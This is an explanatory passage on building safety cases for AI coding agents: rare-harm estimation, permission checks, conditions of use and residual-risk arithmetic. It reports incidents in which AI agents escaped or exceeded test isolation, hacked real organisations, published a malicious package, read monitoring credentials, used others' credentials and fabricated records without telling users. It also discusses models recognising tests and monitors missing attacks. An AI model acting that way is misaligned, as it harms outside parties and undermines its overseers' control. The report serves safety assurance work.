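Forcing a condition works when harm is fairly common once the condition holds. Some harms remain too rare to observe even then. One way to estimate them is importance sampling, in which testers draw from a distribution that makes the rare outcome more likely and then correct for having done so. If p(x) is the probability of an input x in real use and q(x) is its probability in the test, then:

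P(harm) = average, over inputs drawn from q, of [p(x) / q(x)] × harm(x)

Here harm(x) is 1 if the input leads to harm and 0 otherwise. For example, write access is a thousand times as common in the tests as in real use, so each test gets a weight of 1/1,000. The estimate is 30/600 × 1/1,000, or 5 in 100,000. The method needs a known p(x), and it fails without warning if the test distribution leaves out inputs that cause harm in use.

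Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried this on three small language models with one, two and four layers. They picked tokens (words or parts of words) that each model would output for between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion random inputs. To learn the true probabilities, they ran the models on about 4.3 billion inputs for each of eight input distributions. They then limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs, usually too few for plain random sampling to produce the token even once.

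Their importance sampling methods searched for inputs that made the token more likely. Their other approach, activation extrapolation, needed no examples of the rare output. It recorded the model's internal values on ordinary inputs, fitted a probability distribution to them, and calculated how much of that distribution would produce the token. Both approaches beat random sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate. But importance sampling depends on finding inputs that trigger the behaviour, so it is likely to fail when the trigger is well hidden. The test inputs also came from simple formulas that chose each token independently, which made them very different from what customers type.

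In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied models that Anthropic had released publicly. A model's responses to the same query vary, so each query has an elicitation probability, the share of responses that show the unwanted behaviour. A query that looks harmless in one trial may have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000. The researchers measured these probabilities for a small set of queries and used the highest ones to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set.

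The forecast relies on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The researchers convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

If the highest scores follow the pattern known as a Gumbel distribution, the score that only 1 query in n exceeds lies on a straight line:

ln(1/n) = a × score(n) + b

The researchers estimate a and b from the ten highest scores and extend the line to larger n. On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries divides the logarithm of p by the same factor. Suppose the worst query in 100 elicits the behaviour with probability 10⁻⁸, and the worst in 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, so the forecast for the worst query is 10⁻² in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ in 100,000. An evaluator who ran each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly not have seen the behaviour.

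In the main experiment, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and the average error on a logarithmic scale was equivalent to a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores instead of the highest ten. When the researchers used their forecasts to choose between two models for writing attacks, the forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and more so the further they extrapolated.

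Many small probabilities can also add up. If n queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then:

chance of at least one unwanted output = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting the behaviour, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. Jones and colleagues found this pattern in their data, where the overall risk could be high even when no single query regularly elicited the behaviour.

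The hypothetical company could use such forecasts as a warning, but not as a bound. Its budget leaves room for the in-scope harm rate to double, and an error of a factor of 50 would far exceed that. Forecasting also takes much more compute for an agent. The researchers could calculate the probability of a specific text directly from the model in most of their experiments, but the company would have to repeat whole sessions. Running 1,000 tasks 100 times each would take 100,000 sessions.

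More fundamentally, the method forecasts what happens with more queries of the same kind. The researchers did not study changes in the kind of query or attackers who adapt, and their simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the test sets. If every test session lacks write access, the ten highest scores all come from sessions without it, and extending the line can't predict what happens when the model has write access. Nor can it predict an abrupt change just beyond the tested range. The company therefore has to create the omitted condition in testing first and extrapolate only within that condition.

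OpenAI looks for rare failures with a different method, which doesn't measure how often they occur. Its auditor agents, described in *How we measure alignment*, change a model's tasks and surroundings, watch how it responds, and adapt their next attempt. They have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. Jones and colleagues warn that such searches can find behaviour too rare to matter and still miss behaviour that does matter. An auditor's finding is best added to the assumption register as a new row, with its exposure and harm rate still to be measured.

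### Artificial conditions and dangerous tests

A condition that testers create always differs somewhat from the one customers meet. In Siren, for instance, the instructions added urgency or stressed what was at stake. One of the recent models showed signs of suspecting a test in about two thirds of the scenarios, and Infobae reports that Anthropic could not tell whether this suspicion made its models more cautious. OpenAI found that some models prone to reasoning about the evaluation respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in use, so an artificial test may rank two versions of an agent correctly even if it gives the wrong harm rate for each.

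OpenAI tries to make its tests more realistic by building them from real work. It removes identifying details from users' conversations and has a different model continue from the same point. For tasks that involve tools, another language model imitates the tools' responses, using a snapshot of the code and a record of the original session. A model may still detect inconsistencies in those responses.

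If the hypothetical agent is already in limited use, the company can compare its forced tests with real sessions. About 100 of 100,000 customer sessions should have write access, and at a harm rate of 5%, about 5 of those should end in serious harm. If the company finds 15, the tests were too easy. A count of 3 or 8 would not show much either way.

When a condition is too dangerous to create in full, testers can let the agent work up to the harmful step, block that step, and count the attempt as a harm. This usually overcounts harm, because some attempts would have failed. The method works only if the block catches every harmful step, and the test should end at the block, since what the agent does afterwards shows little about what it would have done without one. Live internet access is harder to test this way, because no list of harmful steps is complete. Ryan reports that, after its own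 incidents, Anthropic temporarily stopped many evaluations that gave models internet access and added real-time monitoring to the web-search tests that still needed a connection.

Other conditions have no safe substitute that is realistic enough. Nobody can copy a national payment system together with the banks and shops that rely on it, so a test in a small replica would miss how a failure spreads. The company can still assume that access to the real system would lead to harm every time, and work out how rare that access would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. If the company can't show that access is that rare, it has to block it.

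## Keeping a deployment within its assumed conditions

Blocking access makes an assumption true, so nobody has to work out in detail what would happen if it were false. If the agent runs in a container with no route to a live database, it can't damage the database, either by mistake or by following instructions an attacker has planted.

The hypothetical company removes live write access with a permission check that runs whenever the agent receives or finds a credential. If the credential allows changes to a live system, the check disables it for the session. In the first 100,000 sessions after the change, the company finds 2 in which the agent still had live write access. The upper limit with 95% confidence is about 6 in 100,000, so the company can claim that exposure has fallen from 1 session in 1,000 to at most 1 in 10,000. At the observed harm rate of 5%, write access now adds at most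 0.5 serious harms per 100,000 sessions instead of 5. At the harm rate's upper limit of 6.7%, it adds at most 0.67, which is still below the 1 per 100,000 that the company can allow after counting in-scope harm.

The company now assumes that the check works instead of assuming that the agent has no live write access, and the new assumption needs its own evidence. Testers can plant credentials of every type that customers use, including some for live systems mislabelled as test systems. They can also switch the check off to see whether sessions stop or carry on without it. The company should search the session transcripts for credentials and compare them with the live systems' records of who changed what, rather than rely on the check's own log, which can't show what the check missed.

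The sessions that get past the check may also be more dangerous than the ones it stops. For example, the agent might have found a forgotten password, or an administrator might have bypassed the check during an emergency. At an exposure of 1 in 10,000, the company stays within its budget only if at most 10% of these sessions end in serious harm. The 5% it measured came from sessions with ordinary write access, so the company needs to examine the sessions that get past the check individually.

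An agent or an attacker may also interfere with the barrier. Barrett and colleagues list attacks on the assurance infrastructure as one way harm can occur. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets on the company's own systems, including sensor credentials for its security monitoring tool. The permission check therefore has to run, and its records have to be kept, where the agent can't reach them.

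### Detecting an exit and reaching a safe state

A company can't block some of the conditions it leaves out, such as snow on a self-driving truck's route, so it has to plan for them. In *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) work through the example of trucks that drive themselves between depots, on motorways and slip roads but not in heavy snowfall. They consider it inevitable that a vehicle in an open environment will sometimes leave its operational design domain. When that happens, the truck has to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over and stopping.

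Their argument that an exit causes no unreasonable risk contains three claims: the truck correctly determines the road type and the snowfall, it recognises that these values put it outside its domain, and it then carries out the manoeuvre. The template they start from has only the first two. They add the third in the example, and comment that its absence would point to a flaw in the template. This claim is easy to omit, because a team that has built a good detector may assume that somebody else has dealt with the response.

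The probabilities multiply, with each one conditional on the step before:

share of exits that end safely = P(correct measurement) × P(recognition) × P(safe state reached)

With a hypothetical success rate of 98% for each step, about 94% of exits would end safely. The safety case still has to account for the other 6%, in which the truck keeps driving in conditions nobody designed it for.

Halting a coding agent may not leave the system in a safe state. If the agent is halfway through a database change, stopping it could leave the data unusable. The company might have to undo the unfinished change, withdraw the agent's credentials and hand the task to a person. A less drastic option is to switch the agent to a restricted mode. *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (Weyns and Andersson, 2023) describes a wireless sensor network that raises its transmission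 power when interference grows, which drains the battery faster. Each power setting covers a different part of the network's design domain. An agent could drop to read-only access when a session runs longer than those tested with full access, provided the company has tested the read-only mode at that longer length.

When no configuration covers the current conditions, someone has to change the system. Weyns and Andersson would like systems to eventually make such changes themselves, though they describe their design for this as partly speculative. A safety case would no longer hold after such a change without a new assessment, because the system would be extending its own operating conditions beyond those the evidence covers.

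The response also has to be fast enough. In the UK AI Security Institute's July incident, agents acted outside the scope of a test. According to OpenAI (2026), the evaluation began on 25 July, and the institute noticed the activity on 28 July, when its security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers. The institute then contained the activity within about an hour. Detection took far longer than containment, so a faster shutdown procedure would have saved little time. Anthropic has since built a classifier for its own tests that blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

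Harm may continue after the agent is stopped. Barrett and colleagues raise this as one of the timing problems for the fictional RobotCorp. The company can shut down its coding agent in seconds, but the robots it has already sold will keep running code the agent wrote.

### Indicators that withdraw a claim

Detecting a departure protects one session or one vehicle. A developer also needs to know whether departures have become more common than the safety case assumes. UL 4600, a standard for evaluating the safety of autonomous products, uses safety performance indicators for this. Engineers attach each indicator, a measured quantity with a limit, to a particular claim in the safety case. For the truck, Loba and colleagues suggest measuring the share of heavy snowfalls it fails to detect and the share of minimal risk manoeuvres that reach a safe state.

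When an indicator passes its limit, engineers look for the root cause. They may find that they set the limit badly and adjust it, or they may have to restrict where the truck drives, change its sensors and rewrite part of the argument. Loba and colleagues expect many breaches early in commercial operation, and don't think each one will require a new argument. But they also insist that a deployed system should never have an invalid argument. It is hard to satisfy both positions during an investigation, because nobody yet knows whether the limit or the system is at fault. Since the burden of proof is on the developer, the safer rule is to suspend the claim until the investigation ends. Somebody outside the product team should have to approve any loosening of the limit, because that is the easiest way to end a breach.

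The hypothetical company could count the sessions with live write access in each batch of 100,000. If it counts 4 or fewer, it can still claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 sessions have live write access. If it counts 5 or more, it withdraws the claim, along with everything in the assumption register that depends on it. If it instead waited for equally strong evidence that the claim was false, it would have to count at least 16 such sessions before withdrawing it.

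If the permission check broke completely, exposure would return to 1 in 1,000, and the fifth session with write access would come after about 5,000 sessions on average. By then, the expected number of serious harms from write access would be 0.25. A company that waited for the first such harm would wait about 20,000 sessions on average. Even if the true exposure stays at 2 in 100,000, about 5% of batches will reach the limit by chance and cause a false alarm.

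Agreeing on a limit beforehand also makes it less tempting to explain away a warning. According to an Axios headline, OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

### When isolated tests could reach the internet

In 2026, several AI developers found that tests they believed were isolated had internet access. The results were similar to those of OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in and the institute's incident, but the isolation failed for different reasons.

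| Tests | Internet access | How agents reached outside systems |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own tests, before the Hugging Face break-in | Closed | Escape: the agents exploited a previously unknown flaw |
| Tests built by the company Irregular for several AI developers | Open by mistake | Misconfiguration: the agents used an open path |
| The UK AI Security Institute's tests | Open on purpose | The agents went beyond the scope of the task |

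On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, which involve breaking into a simulated machine and retrieving hidden information. The testers had told them they had no internet access. In four runs, a model attacked a real company whose domain name matched the fictional target's. In another run, a model published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran. Anthropic found the incidents by searching old records. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed anything.

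OpenAI followed on 4 August. Irregular had told the company that a misconfiguration had let OpenAI's models reach the internet, and that one model had exploited a real website with the same name as a fictional target. OpenAI stressed that the models had not made a sophisticated escape. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that a Meta model had also compromised an outside organisation during Irregular's tests.

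Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that internet access was unintentionally available. The company normally checks that an invented name does not belong to a real business, but this time it missed a little-known domain. Irregular traces the problem to a single evaluation scenario, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report that each of its three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. The discrepancy matters because Irregular's customers need to know how far the fault extended before deciding which results to trust.

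OpenAI's own tests failed differently. OpenAI had described the environment as "highly isolated" and later confirmed that it gave the models no direct internet access. Checking the configuration before each run would probably have caught Irregular's mistake, but would have found nothing wrong with OpenAI's setup. Developers can guard against escape only with stronger isolation and deliberate attempts to break it.

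In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reported that the original search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. These included a fourth incident, from January, bringing the total to seven runs. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity. In July, it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, partly because the models wrote that they believed they were in a simulation. It now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. Anthropic had also been partly reassured by one model that stopped when it realised its target was real, but when researchers reran that model from points in the transcript, it usually continued the attack.

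### Why the incident rate does not transfer

The original disclosure reported three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about 2 per 100,000. Those incidents involved six runs, or about 4 per 100,000. Neither rate includes the fourth incident, identified in the correction, and it can't simply be added because it came from transcripts outside the original 141,006. Dividing all seven runs by the 481 million transcripts gives about 1.5 per 100 million. This is roughly 3,000 times lower than the rate for the six runs, mostly because the larger total includes a huge number of transcripts that had nothing to do with hacking exercises.

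Another developer could not work out its own risk even from a complete count. The rate combines how often isolation failed with what the agents did when it failed, and Anthropic has not published the two figures separately. The runs are also not independent, because four of the seven attacked the same company after the same coincidence of names.

The rate of harmful actions also depends heavily on the model. When Anthropic rebuilt one of the exercises as a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The institute's figure of about 8% comes from tests in which internet access was deliberately left open. In an initial scan of its own evaluations, METR (2026) found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. A developer who applied any of these rates to an ordinary coding agent would be guessing, and should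 measure how often its own sandboxes have an open path out and what its agent does when it finds one.

The incidents also show that a new barrier can share the weakness of the old one. Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It has since tested whether various monitors would have caught the three incidents it disclosed in July. Its new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour, and the classifiers it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the malicious package, because the model's reasoning led it to accept the same false assumption that the environment was simulated.

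Anthropic now asks evaluators to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as descriptions of the environment. A model that has been told it has no internet access can take a working connection as a sign that the internet is fake, whereas an instruction still applies if the isolation fails. Anthropic also asks evaluators to confirm that each exercise has a solution, because agents often look outside the intended scope when they can't complete the task within it.

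### Passing conditions on to customers

Some of the assumed conditions are outside the developer's control. The developer can make them conditions of use, which the customer is obliged to meet and on which the safety claim depends. Older industries have formal ways of doing this.

IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, has suppliers provide a safety manual with a component that others will build into such a system. The manual explains how to configure the component and lists the limits and assumptions behind its safety claims. ISO 26262, the equivalent standard for road vehicles, lets a supplier develop a part before knowing which car it will go into. The supplier records its assumptions about the car, usually called assumptions of use, and the carmaker must check that they are true. In railway signalling, EN 50129 requires a safety case to list its safety-related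 application conditions. When the equipment becomes part of a larger system, the safety case for that system must either show that the system meets each condition or pass the condition on to the next user, so that no condition is lost between companies.

Barrett and colleagues propose something similar for AI. RobotCorp's coding agent uses another company's model, so RobotCorp would benefit from a component safety case for that model. But the study finds that frontier developers do not currently supply component safety cases.

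A customer may receive the model without the safeguards the developer relied on. A developer that uses a model internally can depend on its own monitors, access rules and security staff, none of which come with the model. The hypothetical company would face the same problem if it sold its agent to customers who run it in their own scaffold, without the permission check. The developer therefore has to list each safeguard in the condition of use, along with who operates it and which claims no longer hold without it.

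Anthropic's rules for outside evaluators are a partial example. They apply to organisations that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, but not to customers who use the safeguarded versions. Before an evaluation, the organisation should have the model search its sandbox for weaknesses and try to break out, under close supervision and without internet access. During the evaluation, a monitor that has been given the scope of the exercise should end any run that exceeds it. Anthropic is preparing companion rules for partners who use Claude Mythos 5, which also runs without cyber safeguards. These rules set out what partners should do, but don't include a safety case or an estimate of what happens if a partner ignores them.

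A condition of use lowers the risk only to the extent that customers comply with it. If the hypothetical company merely wrote "do not connect the agent to live systems" in its terms of service, it could not set exposure to zero in its calculation and would have to count violations, as it does for the permission check. It should also avoid conditions that customers can't meet, such as reviewing the agent's reasoning when the product doesn't display it.

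### Expiry and reassessment

An assumed condition can become false even when everyone respects it. Irregular points out that someone may register a real domain with the same name as a fictional company after the test's designers have checked the name. The assumption would then be false even though nobody had changed the test. Irregular therefore recommends validating an evaluation again before each run, so that each check is relied on for only one run.

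For other assumptions, the right interval depends on how often they fail and how long a failure goes unnoticed. If a barrier breaks at random, a fault lasts on average for half the time between two checks. As long as faults are rare, this gives:

share of time the barrier is broken ≈ failure rate × interval between checks / 2

Suppose someone accidentally disables the hypothetical permission check once every two years on average. If it were tested every three months, it would be disabled about 6% of the time (0.5 × 0.25 / 2). During that time, exposure would return to 1 in 1,000, which adds about 6 sessions with write access per 100,000 overall and uses up more than half of the claimed limit. Weekly tests would reduce the addition to about 0.5 per 100,000. The three-month expiry in the assumption register is therefore too long for this barrier, unless the company relies on the indicator to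 reveal the fault sooner.

Some changes warrant reassessment before the expiry date. They affect different parts of the argument, so the company doesn't have to redo the whole assessment each time.

| Change | What the company has to reassess |
|---|---|
| A new model version | Harm rates, and whether the agent can get around the permission check |
| A new tool or scaffold | Which systems the agent can reach, and whether the check covers them |
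| A new group of customers | Exposure and the mix of tasks |
| A change to a safeguard | Every claim that depends on it |
| Much heavier use | The annual limit on harm and the conditions set aside in screening |
| An incident at another company | Whether the same barrier could fail in the same way |

Anthropic reassessed after another company's incident. It began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and identified the first three incidents within a day. Loba and colleagues also list new laws, standards and safety mechanisms as possible triggers for reassessment.

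RobotCorp's case raises the related problem that the agent may become more capable during the period a claim covers. A customer may not notice this if the developer updates the model remotely. The conditions of use should therefore require the developer to announce updates in advance, so the customer can repeat the relevant tests before replacing the old version.

When an assumption turns out to have been false for months, the company also has to find the results that relied on it. A commentary in SC Media recommends that evaluators keep a dated record of every run, including the version of the environment, the actual network access and the safeguards on the model. Customers should have a right to hear about a serious fault in any environment their tests used, even one found during someone else's test, and to ask which of their past runs it affected. The commentary warns that old logs may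 have expired and that configurations may have changed without a record of which runs used them. An evaluator without these records would have to withdraw every result that might depend on the faulty environment, including many that were probably sound.

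## Arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable

Tests, barriers and expiry dates cannot reduce the risk of a deployment to zero. Even with its permission check working, the hypothetical company finds a few sessions in which the agent can change a live system. Somebody has to decide whether customers should bear the risk from those sessions and the other risks the company could not remove.

### Residual risk and residual doubt

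Residual risk is the risk of harm that remains after all safety measures are in place, and someone must accept it. Residual doubt is a known weakness in the safety argument that nobody has fixed. The sessions that get past the permission check are a residual risk, because the company knows they occur and has a bound on the harm they do. The possibility that the agent recognised that it was being tested is a residual doubt, because the bound would then be wrong. Better evidence can reduce a doubt without making the agent safer. Adding a barrier can reduce the risk, but it can also introduce a new doubt about whether the barrier works.

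Assurance 2.0, the method behind the RobotCorp case, allows authors to leave some doubts unresolved. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, want an argument to be "indefeasible", which means that its authors have considered every credible objection and are confident that none remains that could change the decision. If authors can't remove a defeater, or choose not to, they can mark it as a residual doubt and assess the rest of the argument as if the doubt had no consequences. They must then justify ignoring it by showing that the risk is below a threshold, given how likely it is that they were wrong to leave the doubt in place and the worst that could happen if they were.

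| Level | Meaning | What the authors may do |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | One doubt alone poses a risk above the threshold | They must remove it or reduce its effect |
| Minor | Each doubt is below the threshold, but many together might exceed it | They must keep count, since 10 may be acceptable and 100 not |
| Manageable | The number and combined severity of a class of minor doubts stay below the threshold | They may leave them |
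| Negligible | Even many similar doubts together stay below the threshold | They may leave them |

An aircraft might be able to withstand the failure of one sensor, and experience might show that this is enough, although two could always fail on the same flight. Bloomfield and Rushby (*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, 2025) write that safety case authors can put a number on their confidence that such a doubt will have no effect, and include that number in the calculation instead of ignoring the doubt.

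Counting doubts is simpler but less useful. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes "Baconian probabilities", written x|y, where y is the number of defeaters in the argument and x is the number its authors have resolved. The RobotCorp case would score about 1|18, because a later version replaced only one of the challenged assumptions. But its authors could raise the score by adding trivial defeaters and answering them. The score also gives a fatal objection the same weight as a minor objection to wording.

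### The form of the argument

An argument that the residual risk is acceptable has six steps:

1. List every source of risk that remains, including the conditions set aside in screening.
2. Give each source a bound.
3. Add the bounds.
4. Compare the total with the risk budget.
5. State how confident the authors are in the total, and which doubts that confidence leaves out.
6. Name the person who accepts the risk, and what would reverse the decision.

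Whoever accepts the remaining risk must understand the argument well enough to reject it. Barrett and colleagues propose that decision-makers sign a statement that their understanding is sufficient for the decision. For each part of the case, the decision-makers record whether they could defend it themselves or are trusting somebody else, and why that trust is justified. They also list what they don't understand and whether the decision depends on it. A manager may need only the result of a test, without knowing how it works internally. But if the decision depends on an assumption the manager can't follow, the manager has to come to understand it, find a good reason to defer to an expert, or decline to decide.

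In the trial, a team member playing the decision-maker reported less confidence in the oversight controls' claimed performance, having been unable to measure it. A written reservation like this is more useful to a reader than a signature alone. The researchers also designed tests, such as planting an error in the safety case to see whether the decision-maker notices it, but have not yet tried them.

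### Rules for accepting risk

Under the simplest acceptance rule, a developer only has to show that the risk is below a fixed limit, as in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues. British safety law is stricter and requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers usually call the result "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal explained that a company may leave out a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

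In its 2001 guide *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, suggests that a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is normally unacceptable. It suggests that a yearly risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between these levels, people may tolerate the risk in return for a benefit, but only if it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

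Suppose a further barrier for a coding agent would prevent 3 serious harms per million sessions, the company runs 10 million sessions a year, and each harm costs customers $100,000. The barrier would prevent 30 harms a year, saving customers $3 million. If it cost $4 million a year, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but ALARP would still require the company to install it, because $4 million is not grossly more than $3 million. This would be true even if the deployment were already within its risk budget.

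Another rule compares the new system with the one it replaces. French railways, for instance, have required a new system to be at least as safe overall as an equivalent existing one. RobotCorp could have used this rule because it already had a safety case it considered adequate for code written by people. The comparison is fair only if people and agents do the same work with the same access. An agent that writes ten times as much code could cause more harm in total even if each change were safer.

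ALARP is the most demanding of these rules for a company that can easily afford more protection, but it depends on putting a price on harm, and people will disagree about the price of a catastrophe. A fixed limit on risk is therefore still useful, with ALARP applied below it.

### The hypothetical sum

The company has a budget of 20 serious harms per million sessions, the same as 2 in 100,000.

| Source of risk | Calculation | Serious harms per million sessions |
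|---|---|---|
| Sessions in scope | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| Live write access | 1 in 10,000 sessions × 6.7% | 6.7 |
| Planted instructions | 1 in 10,000 sessions × 2% | 2 |
| Conditions set aside in screening | Sum of cautious estimates | 0.6 |
| Total | | 19.3 |

The deployment is within its budget of 20 per million, but only by 0.7. When the company set up its screening table, it reserved 2 per million for conditions it set aside and left 8 for everything else outside the in-scope bound. Live write access and planted instructions now take up 8.7, so the company has had to use some of the screening reserve. It has almost nothing left for idealisations. If the weekly tool updates raise the in-scope harm rate by more than 7%, the total will exceed the budget.

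The figure for planted instructions assumes that attackers try in 1 session in 10,000. The company can't establish this rate by sampling, because attackers could try more often tomorrow. It can use the rate only if it monitors attempts and withdraws its claim when they become more common. An increase from 100 to 135 attempts per million sessions would use up the whole margin, and the monitor counts only the attempts it recognises. On the other hand, treating every successful attack as a serious harm probably overstates the risk.

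Test recognition could make three of the four entries too low at once. If the agent recognised 4% of the sessions in each set of tests and behaved well only in those, the true total could be just over 20. This doubt is significant by Bloomfield and Rushby's standard, so the company can't leave it in the case as a residual doubt. A company with a budget of 40 might be able to, because the same weakness may not be a defeater when the margin is wider.

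### Confidence in the total

The in-scope rate, the 6.7% and the 2% are all upper limits with 95% confidence. The company can be sure of the total only if all three limits hold. In the worst case, their chances of being too low add up:

joint confidence ≥ 1 − (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.85

The company also estimated the exposure to live write access from a sample. It found 2 such sessions in 100,000 and claims a rate of no more than 10 in 100,000. It can make that claim with 99.7% confidence, so confidence in the guarantee falls by only about another 0.3 percentage points.

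Bloomfield and Rushby call this calculation the "sum of doubts". It works even if the errors are related, but they no longer recommend it for general use, because confidence keeps falling as one moves up any argument. They give the example of a claim that a company will take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. The company must detect a new attack within a day, revise the safety case within five days, and remove the system within another day. The estimated confidence in these steps was 48%, 81% and 56%. The sum of doubts gives 0% confidence in the whole claim. Multiplying gives about 22%, which is exact here if each estimate assumes that the earlier steps succeeded.

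For an argument divided into separate parts, such as different hazards, Bloomfield and Rushby instead recommend an average weighted by each part's share of the concern. This would be the wrong calculation for the hypothetical sum, where it would give 95%, because an average describes confidence across the parts and one badly underestimated harm rate is enough to push the total over the budget. They also distinguish between confidence that a claim is true and a probability stated inside the claim. The harm rates belong inside the claim, so the company has to calculate how they combine.

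Suppose the company decided before testing that it wanted 95% confidence in the total. It can divide the permitted 5% chance of error equally among the three limits, so each needs about 98.3% confidence.

| | Each limit at 95% | Each limit at 98.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in scope | 10 | 13.7 |
| Live write access | 6.7 | 7.2 |
| Planted instructions | 2 | 2.7 |
| Conditions set aside | 0.6 | 0.6 |
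| Total per million sessions | 19.3 | 24.2 |
| Guaranteed joint confidence | 85% | 95% |

The total of 24.2 exceeds the budget of 20, so the case fails even though the agent and the test results are the same. Dividing the 5% unequally lowers the total only to about 22.6.

More tests of live write access would help little, because the agent caused serious harm in 5% of them and the limit can't fall much below that. More in-scope testing would help more, since about 434,000 harm-free sessions instead of 300,000 would bring the total to 20. The company would have to count any serious harm in the extra sessions and could not go back to the earlier result. The most effective fix would be to give the agent no network route to any live system. That would remove one of the uncertain limits as well as its harm, and the total at 95% joint confidence would be about 15.4, plus a small amount for the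 chance that the isolation fails.

The company could also use a less pessimistic calculation, since all three rates are unlikely to be at their upper limits together. If it treats every possible rate as equally likely before the tests, and the chance errors in the three samples as independent, the 95% limit for the total is about 17. The method is reasonable because the samples came from separate sessions. But a company that chooses it only after seeing the total of 24.2 gives itself a second chance to pass, so it should choose the method beforehand or let an independent reviewer decide. Neither calculation covers a bias that affects every test, such as test recognition.

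The hypothetical company could also release in stages. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how aircraft makers could first seek confidence in just the first few months and the first few aeroplanes, then use that experience to support a claim about a longer period. The company could similarly collect the missing 134,000 sessions from a small group of customers. At a rate of 24.2 serious harms per million sessions, those customers would suffer about 3, so they should know about the risk and agree to it.

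Before release, the company also has to write down what would reverse the decision. It already withdraws its claim about live write access after 5 sessions with that access in a batch of 100,000, and it can set a similar limit for attempted attacks. A deployment exactly at its budget for serious harms would produce 2 per 100,000 sessions on average, and 6 or more less than 2% of the time, so 6 would be strong evidence against the safety case. The company should still investigate the first serious harm, because one harm can reveal a route that nobody had listed.

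OpenAI reversed a decision of this kind when it paused internal use of its long-running model. It later restored limited access, monitoring whole sequences of actions and giving users more control.

### A limit divided among unwritten cases

The RobotCorp study contains the most detailed published attempt to divide a risk limit for an AI coding agent. In it, Barrett and colleagues set out to argue that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. They define unacceptable harm as a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty over the lifetime of the products that contain the agent's code.

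| Source of harm | Allocation | Who makes the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 | A separate case on misuse |
| Mistakes by the agent | 1 in 40,000 | Another separate case |
| Scheming by the agent | 1 in 40,000 | The RobotCorp case |

The allocations add up to the limit of 1 in 10,000, but the team left three quarters of that limit to safety cases outside its project, so the total won't be demonstrated until someone writes them. If the misuse case supported only an upper bound of 1 in 10,000, misuse would use the entire limit and leave nothing for mistakes or scheming.

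Allocations can be added only if the branches together cover every kind of harm. The RobotCorp rule assigns a harm with several causes to the branch of its dominant cause. But if an outsider persuades a scheming agent to sabotage a robot, two teams might each assign the harm to the other's branch. The researchers list this as a defeater because they haven't tested the rule on such cases.

The scheming branch has another gap. The agent could cause harm through the code in RobotCorp's products or by acting directly on the company's own systems, and the researchers acknowledge that they have not yet divided the scheming allocation between these routes. But they set a target of 1 in 40,000 for product code alone, which is the whole allocation. Taken literally, this leaves nothing for direct attacks on finance systems or contracts, where their stated aim is only an "acceptable residual risk".

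The researchers acknowledge in their list of defeaters that they did not derive the 1 in 10,000 limit, which may be too strict or too lenient. If RobotCorp renewed the claim every quarter, it would be accepting about a 1 in 2,500 chance of such harm per year. A hundred similar companies would together have about a 4% chance per year of causing at least one such harm, if their risks were independent. A regulator might object to that even if each company found its own risk acceptable. RobotCorp could derive a better limit from the risk it already accepts from human programmers, or from what its customers and their employees would tolerate.

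The researchers acknowledge that this work is at an early stage. They had not gathered the evidence for the new controls or analysed the residual risk, so they had the fictional managers decide whether to pay for more controls and evidence instead of whether to deploy the agent. This is a sensible use of an incomplete case, although the researchers note that they would also need to compare the cost of the controls with the gain in productivity, which they have not done.

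### The scope of developers' risk arguments

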